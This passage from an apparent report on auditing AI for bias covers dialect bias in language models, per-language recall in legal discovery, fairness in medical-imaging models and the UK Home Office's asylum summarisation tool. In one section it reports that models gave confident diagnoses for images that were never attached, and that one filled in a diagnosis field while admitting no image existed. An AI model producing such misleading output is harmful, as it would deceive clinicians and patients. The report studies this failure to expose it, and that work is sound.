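| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

One could defend the first result by arguing that many offices expect standard English and "unprofessional" merely describes this convention. That argument does not apply to the results for anger and toxicity, because both versions of a message have the same meaning.

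The sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, and writing produced this way can sound unnatural. Tests of reward models suggest that this matters. These models score possible answers, and developers use them to train language models towards the answers people prefer. All 17 reward models tested in *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) scored standard English answers higher than versions that software had converted into AAE. On pairs written by people, only six clearly favoured standard English, while nine clearly favoured AAE. The human-written texts were not answers to a question, so the two tests differ in more than naturalness, but the reversal is a reason for caution about relying on converted text.

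Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often when the text was in AAE. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn less about how to respond well to AAE speakers. This is a plausible source of dialect bias, though the researchers did not test for the effect in a finished language model.

Names had much smaller effects than dialect in Törnberg's tests. Replacing a White-sounding name with a Black-sounding one made models 6 points less likely to call a person self-disciplined and about 1 point more likely to call them aggressive, but 3 points more likely to call them hireable. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for the best-known form of name discrimination. A test that swaps only the names in witness statements would therefore miss most of the dialect bias. Redacting the names before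 a prosecutor reads the file would not remove that bias, because the quoted speech stays in.

Suppose investigators use a model to find threatening messages on seized phones, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages in standard English and 14% in AAE, a gap as large as the one Törnberg found for toxicity. Given 1,000 harmless messages of each kind, an investigator who reads only the flagged messages would see 50 in standard English and 140 in AAE, and may form a view of the AAE speakers before finding any evidence. In a workplace investigation, a model with the same bias could flag an employee's complaint as a threat. With witness statements, the more likely danger is that a model marks the speaker as hostile or unreliable, and a lawyer then decides not to call that witness.

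Checking the model against human labels may not reveal dialect bias. Earlier research cited by Mire and colleagues found that human labellers were also more likely to call tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive. Lawyers who create the reference answers may share that bias, so at least some of them should know the dialect well. The wording of the questions also matters. "Does the writer say they will hurt someone?" depends less on an impression of the writer than "Is this message aggressive?", although Törnberg did not test whether narrower questions reduce the gap.

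### Finding documents for a lawsuit

During discovery, the search for relevant documents in a US lawsuit, lawyers are poor judges of what share they have found. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was about 20%. Parties now measure this share, called recall, by sampling, and courts have come to expect them to do so when they use AI.

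Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a procedure for testing generative models in legal document review. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, but the statistics they use are standard. Lawyers first write a prompt describing what counts as relevant and refine it on a small set of documents. They then draw a random sample of about 1,000 new documents, which qualified reviewers label without seeing the model's answers. The reviewers may recheck any disagreements, as long as they log each change. If recall and precision (the legal term for positive predictive value) are good enough, the model labels the whole collection. The lawyers usually take another random sample at the end, because the collection or their understanding of the case may have changed.

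They often also report elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. In one example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a party searches 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Yet the estimated recall is only 67%, and the true figure could be from 41% to 83%.

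All these figures describe the whole collection. Suppose warehouse workers sue their employer over unsafe conditions, and the employer's files include messages in Spanish.

| | English | Spanish | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Relevant documents | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Relevant documents the model finds | 4,050 | 200 | 4,250 |
| Recall | 90% | 40% | 85% |

Overall recall is an average of the two groups' recall, weighted by their shares of the relevant documents:

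0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

This is above the 75% or 80% that lawyers often treat as acceptable. If the model also wrongly flags 750 documents, its precision is 85% and its elusion rate is 0.8%. Every figure in the employer's report looks good, but the workers never see 300 of the 500 relevant messages in Spanish. Those messages may include the first warnings about a dangerous machine.

The usual sample would probably not expose this. A random 1,000 documents would contain about 50 relevant ones, of which about five would be in Spanish. If the model had found two of those five, few lawyers would suspect a problem. A separate sample of 400 Spanish documents would contain about 20 relevant ones. If the model had found eight, the 95% confidence interval for its recall in Spanish would run from about 22% to 61%. That range is wide, but it excludes 90%, and getting it requires reading only 400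 more documents.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample for most cases. They would sample subgroups separately only where there is a specific reason to expect differences. Their example subgroups are defined by who held the files, date, document type and review method. A second language is surely also a good enough reason, because the prompt and most of the documents on which the lawyers refined it are probably in English.

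Some older systems that are still in use could make the problem worse. They learn continuously from reviewers' decisions and keep reordering the queue so that the documents most likely to be relevant come first. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such a system can miss relevant documents that it consistently scores low. If the early reviewers see almost nothing in Spanish, the software learns little about what a relevant Spanish message looks like, keeps ranking such messages low, and may never show them to anyone.

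Search researchers have met the same difficulty outside the law. *SHIFT* (2026) points out that a multilingual search system can score well by retrieving mostly documents in the language of the query. It proposes a separate measure:

target-language recall = relevant documents retrieved in other languages ÷ all relevant documents in other languages

In the warehouse case with an English prompt, this is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%. Once litigants have sampled each language, they could report it beside overall recall with little extra work.

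Dialect is harder to check because software that sorts files by language does not usually separate dialects. Language identification also works less well on AAE, according to earlier research cited by Mire and colleagues. A practical substitute is to sample by source, for example by comparing the warehouse's group chats with the managers' emails. This would not separate the effects of dialect from those of spelling, slang and message length, but a large gap would still show that the search was missing what the workers wrote.

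No published audit appears to compare a discovery tool's recall across languages, dialects or groups of people. Lawyers and vendors may have checked this privately, since the documents in a lawsuit are often confidential. Human reviewers may not do better than the tools. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which people found about 55% of the relevant documents and a generative system found 96%. A fair comparison would test both the tool and reviewers who read Spanish well on the Spanish messages.

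Privilege review needs a similar check. Before handing anything over, lawyers can sample the documents that the model marked as not privileged. If they find no privileged documents in a sample of n, they can use the "rule of three" to conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is at most about 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 300, that limit is about 1%. If only 30 of those 300 are in Spanish, the limit for Spanish documents is about 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, so up to one in ten of them could still contain a worker's or manager's private exchange with a lawyer.

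## Testing models that read medical images and scanned documents

An image model can separate sick patients from healthy ones equally well in two groups and still miss much more disease in one of them. This happens when the hospital applies the same cut-off score to everyone and the model gives one group lower scores overall.

### Scoring an image model by group

The model gives each image a score for a condition, and the software flags images that score above a threshold, which is normally the same for all patients. Researchers often judge such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

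In this invented example, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, everyone in group B scores half a point lower than comparable patients in group A, and the threshold is 1.16.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the disease | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average score with the disease | 2 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 5% |

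Subtracting half a point from every score in group B doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is the same. But the model misses 37% of disease cases in group B and 20% in group A.

X-ray datasets usually include a "no finding" label, which means that the image shows none of the listed diseases. A model underdiagnoses when it gives this label to a sick patient. Underdiagnosis is a false positive for the "no finding" label but a false negative for a disease label, so comparing published rates requires knowing which label they refer to.

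Calibration matters most near the threshold. For example, a model might flag patients who score above 0.3. If 30% of the group A patients who score close to 0.3 have the disease, but 45% of those in group B do, patients in group B have to be at higher risk before the model flags them. Equal error rates and good calibration can conflict in medical imaging, as they do elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that models that predict "no finding" tended to have larger gaps in calibration when they had smaller gaps in error rates. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

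### Missed disease and recognised race

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present the best-known evidence of unequal underdiagnosis. They trained classifiers on public chest X-rays from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-CXR dataset), Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and the US National Institutes of Health, and on all three sets combined. The combined set had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients.

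In the Boston data, the classifier wrongly gave "no finding" more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It also made this error more often for Hispanic women than for white women. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. A model that was less accurate for a group would probably make more errors of both kinds, so this pattern looks more like the downward shift in group B's scores.

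The NIH data showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The over-80 figure came from very few images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. The Boston records gave race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, so those comparisons left out about 100,000 X-rays.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone, which radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. On images from sources other than the training data, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

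The team could not find out how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached only about 0.65. In most cases a ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole image, and prediction stayed above chance when the researchers shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. Blacking out part of an X-ray is therefore unlikely to hide a patient's race from a model.

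### Why the gaps arise

Researchers disagree about whether models miss more disease in some groups because the models can detect a patient's group from the image. If fewer Black patients had the disease label in the training data, for instance, a model could learn the shortcut of lowering the disease score of every patient who looks Black. The differences in missed disease could also come from differences in the patients' diseases, the labels or the way staff took the images.

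Yang and colleagues' 2024 study is the strongest evidence that disease models use demographics as shortcuts. They froze each model and trained a small output layer to predict demographics from its internal representations. Models that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps between demographic groups in the rate of missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in "no finding" models and 0.71 for race in models that detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. But a correlation across models doesn't establish the cause, since some other feature of the training could affect both.

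Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that a model can encode race without using it. The output layer that predicts race learns its own weights, and the layer that predicts disease may give the same information no weight. Evidence from mammograms supports this distinction. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports that race was about equally predictable from three breast-density models, whether or not their training data included racial variation. A model can't learn a racial shortcut from data in which race doesn't vary, so some racial information must come with ordinary image features.

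Glocker and colleagues also resampled their test sets to balance race and match the groups on age and disease rates. The table shows their results for the Boston data.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for "no finding", original test set | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wrongly given "no finding", original | 19% | 25% |
| Wrongly given "no finding", matched | 20% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, original | 84% | 79% |
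| Effusions detected, matched | 85% | 80% |

Matching removed most of the gap in "no finding" but left the gap in detected effusions unchanged. Differences in the mix of diseases may explain why the "no finding" gap shrank. Suppose a model wrongly classifies as healthy 10% of patients with an effusion and 40% of patients with a small lung lesion, whatever their race. If 70% of sick White patients have an effusion and 30% have a lesion, the model underdiagnoses 19% of them. If 40% of sick Black patients have an effusion and 60% have a lesion, it underdiagnoses 28%. In the Boston data, effusions appeared on 27% of White patients' images and 16% of Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also found that underdiagnosed patients were more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion than sick patients in general.

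When Glocker and colleagues tested a Stanford-trained model on the Boston patients, the two figures for "no finding" were again 19% and 25%. They take this as a sign that the gap comes from the patients tested rather than from the model's training. This is good evidence, but both models were trained on data from US hospitals, with labels that software extracted from reports, so they could share a fault.

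*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the way staff take an X-ray also affects race recognition. For example, patients too ill to stand often have an X-ray taken from the front at the bedside, which looks different from the standard view taken from behind. The paper also found that correcting for such technical factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences between images. These factors probably don't fully explain race recognition, because Gichoya and colleagues' models still recognised race in images from a single location and type of machine.

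Another possibility is that the labels contain more missed diagnoses for some groups than for others. Matching groups by recorded disease can't correct this, because it relies on the records being accurate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that their own labels might have this bias, and that nobody had checked how well the labelling software worked for different groups.

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) tried to remove the racial signal from X-rays. They trained disease models on images from Boston and tested them on images from Stanford. Hiding everything outside the lungs lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average gap in diagnostic AUROC between races stayed at about 0.08. Cropping to a box around the lungs removed less racial information, yet the gap fell to 0.07. If shortcuts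 caused most of the gap, the method that removed more racial information should have shrunk it more, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### An audit of 133 models

The largest recent audit, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), covers many of the pretrained encoders that hospitals and companies might now build on. The researchers froze 13 public encoders, including RAD-DINO, and added a small output layer for each condition, producing 117 chest X-ray models and 16 models for skin and eye images. They set each model's threshold to detect 80% of disease cases in a validation set and applied that threshold to all patients.

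| Racial gaps in the 117 chest X-ray models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in true positive rate | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

Each gap is the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest results, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points in Boston and 3 in Stanford.

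Fewer false alarms tended to go with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 28% of White patients' healthy images and 13% of Hispanic patients'. It detected 70% of disease in White patients but only 50% in Hispanic patients. An audit of false positives alone would have suggested that the models favoured Hispanic patients. The gaps in detection weren't statistically significant for any single model, probably because few images show any given disease, and the test data included only 552 Hispanic patients.

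The absence of significant AUROC gaps also does not rule out that the models rank images somewhat less well for some groups. In Boston, the typical gap was 0.060, but a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

In the audit, an untrained encoder with random weights produced a racial gap in false positives about as large as the trained encoders did, and pretraining on racially balanced images didn't shrink the gap. Shortcuts learned in pretraining therefore look unlikely to be the main cause, although the output layer could still learn shortcuts from the disease labels. Age and X-ray view don't fully account for the gap either, since it remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when the researchers compared patients of similar age, in the same hospital, with the same view.

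Most of the gaps between insurance groups were no longer significant when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age. Patients over 60 accounted for 81% of the Medicare images but 28% of the Medicaid images, so some of the underdiagnosis that the 2021 study found in Medicaid patients may reflect their age rather than their insurance.

Pooling hospitals or treating every image as independent could easily mislead an auditor looking for racial gaps. When the researchers pooled all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, though none did within either hospital that recorded race. Racial groups made up different shares of each hospital's patients, so the pooled result partly compared hospitals. The researchers also shuffled the race labels at random, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a gap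 in false positives 52% of the time, because one patient can have many similar X-rays. Resampling whole patients reduced this to the intended 5%.

*OphMAE* (2026) compares two eye-imaging foundation models and reports that AUROC, which measures ranking, was typically almost equal across sexes and races, but missed-disease rates and predictive values often varied substantially.

### Moving a model to another hospital

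A model that treats groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, many with methods designed to reduce unfairness, and tested them on images from elsewhere. The most accurate models in Boston were usually the most accurate at the new sites, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

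A "no finding" model trained at Stanford had no significant gap between men and women there. At a hospital in Boston, the different patients and images raised its underdiagnosis rate by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The team also studied how a developer could choose a model for a hospital whose data the developer had never seen. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. This also supports the shortcut explanation for at least some of the unfairness that appears when a model is used at a new site.

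The problem may be worse where patients differ more from those in the training data. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that imported X-ray software can fail for former miners in Southern Africa, who may have tuberculosis, silicosis (scarring from inhaled dust) or both. One of the researchers on the 2024 study said that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients (MIT, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, 2024). A small clinic can't do that, but it can test the model on a sample of its own images before using it.

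### A vision-language model and radiologists

CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without diagnosis labels. To check for pneumonia, it compares the image with two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and measures which fits better.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the vision-language model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The model matched or exceeded the radiologists' accuracy on three conditions, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its rate of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women.

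The study is important because it gives a human benchmark, but it can't support very precise conclusions about race. Only about 5% of the images in the full Stanford dataset are of Black patients. If the test set is similar, it has about 36 such images, and fewer with any one disease. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are implausibly small for 666 images. They probably come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same images, which would greatly exaggerate the certainty of the results.

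The team also tested CheXzero on 39,053 Spanish X-rays covering 48 kinds of finding. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45. For breathing tubes in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, probably because at least one age group had very few patients.

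Training CheXzero without labels did not clearly make it more or less fair than an ordinary classifier of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston test images, while the ordinary classifier generally had smaller gaps on images from other hospitals. CheXzero's internal representations predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.78, while the radiologists did little better than guess on the same images.

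### Diagnosis without an image

An auditor can run an identity-swap test on a vision-language model by changing only the text that comes with the image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) went further and left out the image. Each prompt claimed that one image was attached, asked for a diagnosis and, in most cases, gave the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra sent 11,700 such requests to three models, which had to fill in a form but could leave its diagnosis field empty.

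Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always left the diagnosis blank. Claude Opus 4.7 usually did too, with some striking exceptions, while GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for every kind of patient. The table shows the most common diagnosis and how often the model gave it.

| Stated patient | Claude, "skin mole" | GPT-5.4, chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated | None | Pneumonia, 7% |
| White man, 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Chronic lung disease, 41% |
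| White woman, 65 | Melanoma, 5% | Hiatal hernia, 43% |
| White man, 32 | Harmless mole, 3% | Collapsed lung, 54% |
| Black man, 32 | None | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| Black woman, 32 | None | Sarcoidosis, 77% |

Vohra measured how far a stated identity changed the answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of answer frequencies and M is their average, then:

JSD = ½ Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

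The divergence between two sets of answer frequencies is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. When the prompt said the mole belonged to an older white man, Claude answered "melanoma" 94% of the time and gave no diagnosis the other 6%. It never gave a diagnosis when the prompt stated no identity. The average of the two sets is 47% "melanoma" and 53% no diagnosis, which gives a divergence of 0.83. Rewording the prompt while keeping the identity produced a divergence of at most 0.08.

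The effect could depend on a single word. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude declined every time for the same patient, while GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for an older brown woman hardly changed. An audit that uses only one wording could therefore miss the problem or make it look universal.

Melanoma is more common in older white people, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models' answers may partly reflect base rates. Vohra accepts that the experiment can't separate this from bias. A base rate still can't replace a scan, and a doctor who received the answer "sarcoidosis" would assume that the answer was based on one.

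In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in the explanation that there was no image but still filled in the form's diagnosis field. A hospital system that copied only that field into the patient's record would omit the warning, making the error harder to catch. The prompt's false claim about an attachment probably made such answers more likely, but a real system could include the same claim if a file failed to load. Software can prevent this by checking that an image has arrived before accepting a diagnosis.

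### Skin images

Skin cancer models are an obvious place to look for racial bias because the images show skin colour. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or harmless, and compared their results across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). They found no significant gap between skin types on any measure.

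This result is only weak reassurance because the test had 2,394 images of skin types I and II but only 689 of types V and VI, and just a fraction of those 689 show cancer. A gap in AUROC had to reach about 0.074 to count as statistically significant. A hospital with many dark-skinned patients would need to test the model on a larger sample of its own, using biopsy results as the reference answers where possible.

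The same models also had gaps by age and sex, which an audit comparing only skin types would have missed. The typical difference in false positive rate between the highest and lowest age groups was 32 percentage points, and seven of the eight models detected cancer at significantly different rates in men and women.

### Photographs and scanned documents

Courts and agencies handle many non-medical images, such as identity photographs, pictures of injuries and scans of handwritten forms. The closest evidence is about photographs of faces. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 of these, with questions about hiring, law and health. Many of the questions, such as whether someone was a security threat, can't be answered from a face, so the right response was "Cannot tell".

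On average, the models gave the right response to only 60% of the legal questions and 57% of the health questions. Llama-3.2-Vision did worst, answering 99% of the time when the photograph could not support an answer. This rate differed between groups by only 0.7 percentage points, so the model would have passed a test for equal treatment even though it judged nearly everyone by their face.

Image search has a similar weakness. Investigators may search thousands of photographs from a seized phone by typing a description. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested four image-text models by having each find the 100 faces that best matched each of 33 health jobs. Depending on the model, men made up 88% to 95% of the results for "ambulance driver", 1% to 10% for "nurse" and 13% to 81% for "dermatologist". The photographs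 mostly showed faces, and the bias might be smaller if they also showed a uniform or workplace. Still, a lawyer looking for photographs of a male nurse could easily miss them.

Neither study tests how models read photographs submitted as evidence. An asylum applicant may submit pictures of scars or bruises, and bruises can be harder to see on dark skin. An auditor could collect photographs of similar injuries on different skin tones, use a doctor's examination notes as the reference answers, and compare how often the model reports the injuries across skin tones.

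None of the imaging studies described here measures how well models read handwriting, poor scans or names in other scripts, so an office that uses a model to read such documents can't rely on their results. The hotel cleaner's 600 pages might include faxed, handwritten notes from a small clinic, while a wealthier claimant's file is all typed. If the model misreads handwriting, it will miss more of her evidence, even if her identity has no effect on its output.

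Names need their own check, because a model that reads every character equally well can still make more errors with some groups' names. If it reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 6-letter name entirely right 94% of the time (0.99⁶) but a 25-letter name only 78% of the time (0.99²⁵). An agency that matches files by exact name would then fail more often to match the records of people with long names. Names from other scripts can also have several valid spellings. The Russian name Юлия, for example, can be written as Yulia, Iuliia or Julia. The auditor should accept every valid spelling when scoring the model's reading, then separately count how often the agency's software fails to connect a person's records.

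To isolate the effect of handwriting, the auditor can have several people copy the same typed statement by hand, scan the copies at the quality the office usually receives, and compare the facts the model extracts from each. The auditor can then check real files from each group to see how common difficult pages are. The test should also include blank and unreadable pages, because a model that invents a diagnosis for a missing X-ray may also invent the contents of a page it can't read.

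## Checking a system whose output feeds real decisions

Testing a model before an office uses it shows what the model writes, but whether it harms anyone also depends on which files the office gives it, how carefully staff read the output, and whether anyone corrects mistakes. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and the public record on this tool is unusually detailed. Specialists have measured how often the summaries are flawed, but nobody has published data on whether flawed summaries led to wrong refusals or affected some nationalities more than others.

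### The asylum pilot

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for the caseworker. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The report was published by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. The caseworkers logged 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. Both trials took place in the same two offices, which the department chose because they were available.

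According to their own records, caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 fewer minutes reviewing transcripts, a 32% reduction. That implies about 72 minutes without summaries and 49 with them.

Specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality, but this result reflects the tool combined with the specialists' checks, so the pilot provides little evidence about decisions made with unchecked summaries.

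The evaluation also reports that 23% of the 26 users who answered its survey, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often don't notice what influences them.

### What the pilot could have detected

The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between the test and comparison groups for the most common nationality. It acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test outcomes fully for all characteristics.

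Suppose 9% of summaries were flawed for one group and 18% for another. By the usual sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 220 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot's test group had 334 cases in total. If those had split evenly between the two groups, the pilot could have reliably detected a gap only if the worse rate was at least about 20%. If one nationality had supplied a tenth of the cases, its error rate would have had to be at least about 32% for the pilot to reliably detect the gap.

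The comparison of outcomes was weaker still, because the comparison group was small. If caseworkers normally granted half of all claims, the pilot could have reliably detected a change in the grant rate only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. For the most common nationality, the threshold would have been about 36 points if that nationality made up a fifth of the cases in each group. Caseworkers also handled several cases each, so the real thresholds were probably higher.

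The Home Office could still learn from the pilot by counting the removed summaries for each nationality and interview language. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) pointed out that this breakdown was unknown. The counts could show where to look first for bias, but they wouldn't settle whether the tool is fair.

### After the rollout

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, and specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the counts from the department's replies to freedom of information requests.

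| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 139 | 68% |
| Failed the first check | 45 | 22% |
| Neither passed nor failed in the published figures | 19 | 9% |
| Failed a second check (of 56 examined) | 30 | 15% |

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), an account of the Open Rights Group's full report, confirms the 22% and the 30 failures out of 56. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 28% for the first figure and about 10% to 20% for the 30 failures as a share of all 203.

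The Open Rights Group contrasts both figures with the pilot's 9%, but the two checks used different standards. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries with missing information. In the later check, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but as Illingworth notes, a poor score there cannot make a summary fail. A specialist might still mark a very incomplete summary as not useful, but one that reads well and omits a single decisive threat could pass. The later figures may therefore exclude the error that matters most to a claimant.

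The specialists checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the estimate multiplies the average number of cases the department handles in a month, 17,515, by four. A random sample of 203 would measure the overall error rate about as precisely for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so the small percentage that critics have focused on doesn't limit that precision. The error rates become much less precise when an auditor divides the sample by nationality. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample has about 20 summaries, and four failures among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

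The low percentage also means almost nobody found and fixed the flawed summaries. If the sample was representative and the estimate of 70,000 is right, between 10,000 and 16,000 summaries that would have failed a check reached caseworkers in four months. The number that changed a decision is unknown.

### The Home Office's reply

Ministers respond that people decide the claims. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) said that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. Quality checks on decisions cover whether the caseworker considered every document.

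Illingworth argues that the claimed time saving undermines this reply, because caseworkers would otherwise spend those 23 minutes reading the transcript. The suspicion is fair but unproven, since a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story may read the full version faster without skipping anything. The department could find out by logging which pages caseworkers open. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the department does not require caseworkers to check a summary against the transcript. The pilot summaries gave no transcript references for their facts, so caseworkers had to search the transcript to check one.

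Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even a tenth of the summaries were flawed, caseworkers reported only about one in every thousand flawed ones. The reports may help to fix individual errors, but they can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

The department also relies on its existing quality checks, which find many problems. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, before the national rollout. Another 40% were unsatisfactory but probably had the right outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome. The Home Office's own analysis put the satisfactory share at 62%. Human casework is therefore an imperfect benchmark, and a good summary might well improve it.

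But those checks could easily miss harm from a bad one. They covered about 3,040 decisions in the year. Comparing two years of that size could reliably reveal a rise in wrong decisions from 6% to about 8%, but detecting a rise to 7% would take about 9,500 checked decisions a year. Differences between groups are harder to detect, partly because the data are poor. An earlier inspection had recommended that the Home Office routinely collect data on vulnerability and protected characteristics, such as sex, race and disability. That recommendation was still open during Tuckett's inspection, and the department had until March 2026 to act on it.

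The Home Office says it completed equality impact assessments for the pilots. In April, Tapp said in another written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that officials were updating the assessments and intended to publish them in due course. Alsherif and Deen found none published by June.

A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' countries. Norris said in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but a later minister confirmed in August that this testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. An error in the tool's answers could affect every claimant from one country, so it needs at least as much monitoring as the summaries do.

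The Law Platform, a legal news site, reported that the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced child marriage and years of abuse. The refusal letter relied on a July 2021 policy note about protection for women in Morocco, but a judge found that the note did not exist. AI use in the letter is suspected but not proved. Tuckett separately found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, so audits should cover the tools people actually use as well as the approved ones.

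### Whether a human reader removes the bias

Human review removes a model's bias only if reviewers catch nearly all of its errors, or catch a larger share of them for the group with more errors. Suppose 9% of summaries are flawed for one nationality and 18% for another. If caseworkers catch half of the flawed summaries in each group, 4.5% and 9% remain, so the second group's rate is still twice as high. If they catch 70% for the first group but only 40% for the second, perhaps because they know less about that country, 2.7% and 10.8% remain, and the second group's rate is now four times as high.

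Experiments with clinicians suggest that people catch far too few of a model's biased errors. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Without advice, they treated the men alike regardless of race or religion. When a biased model recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

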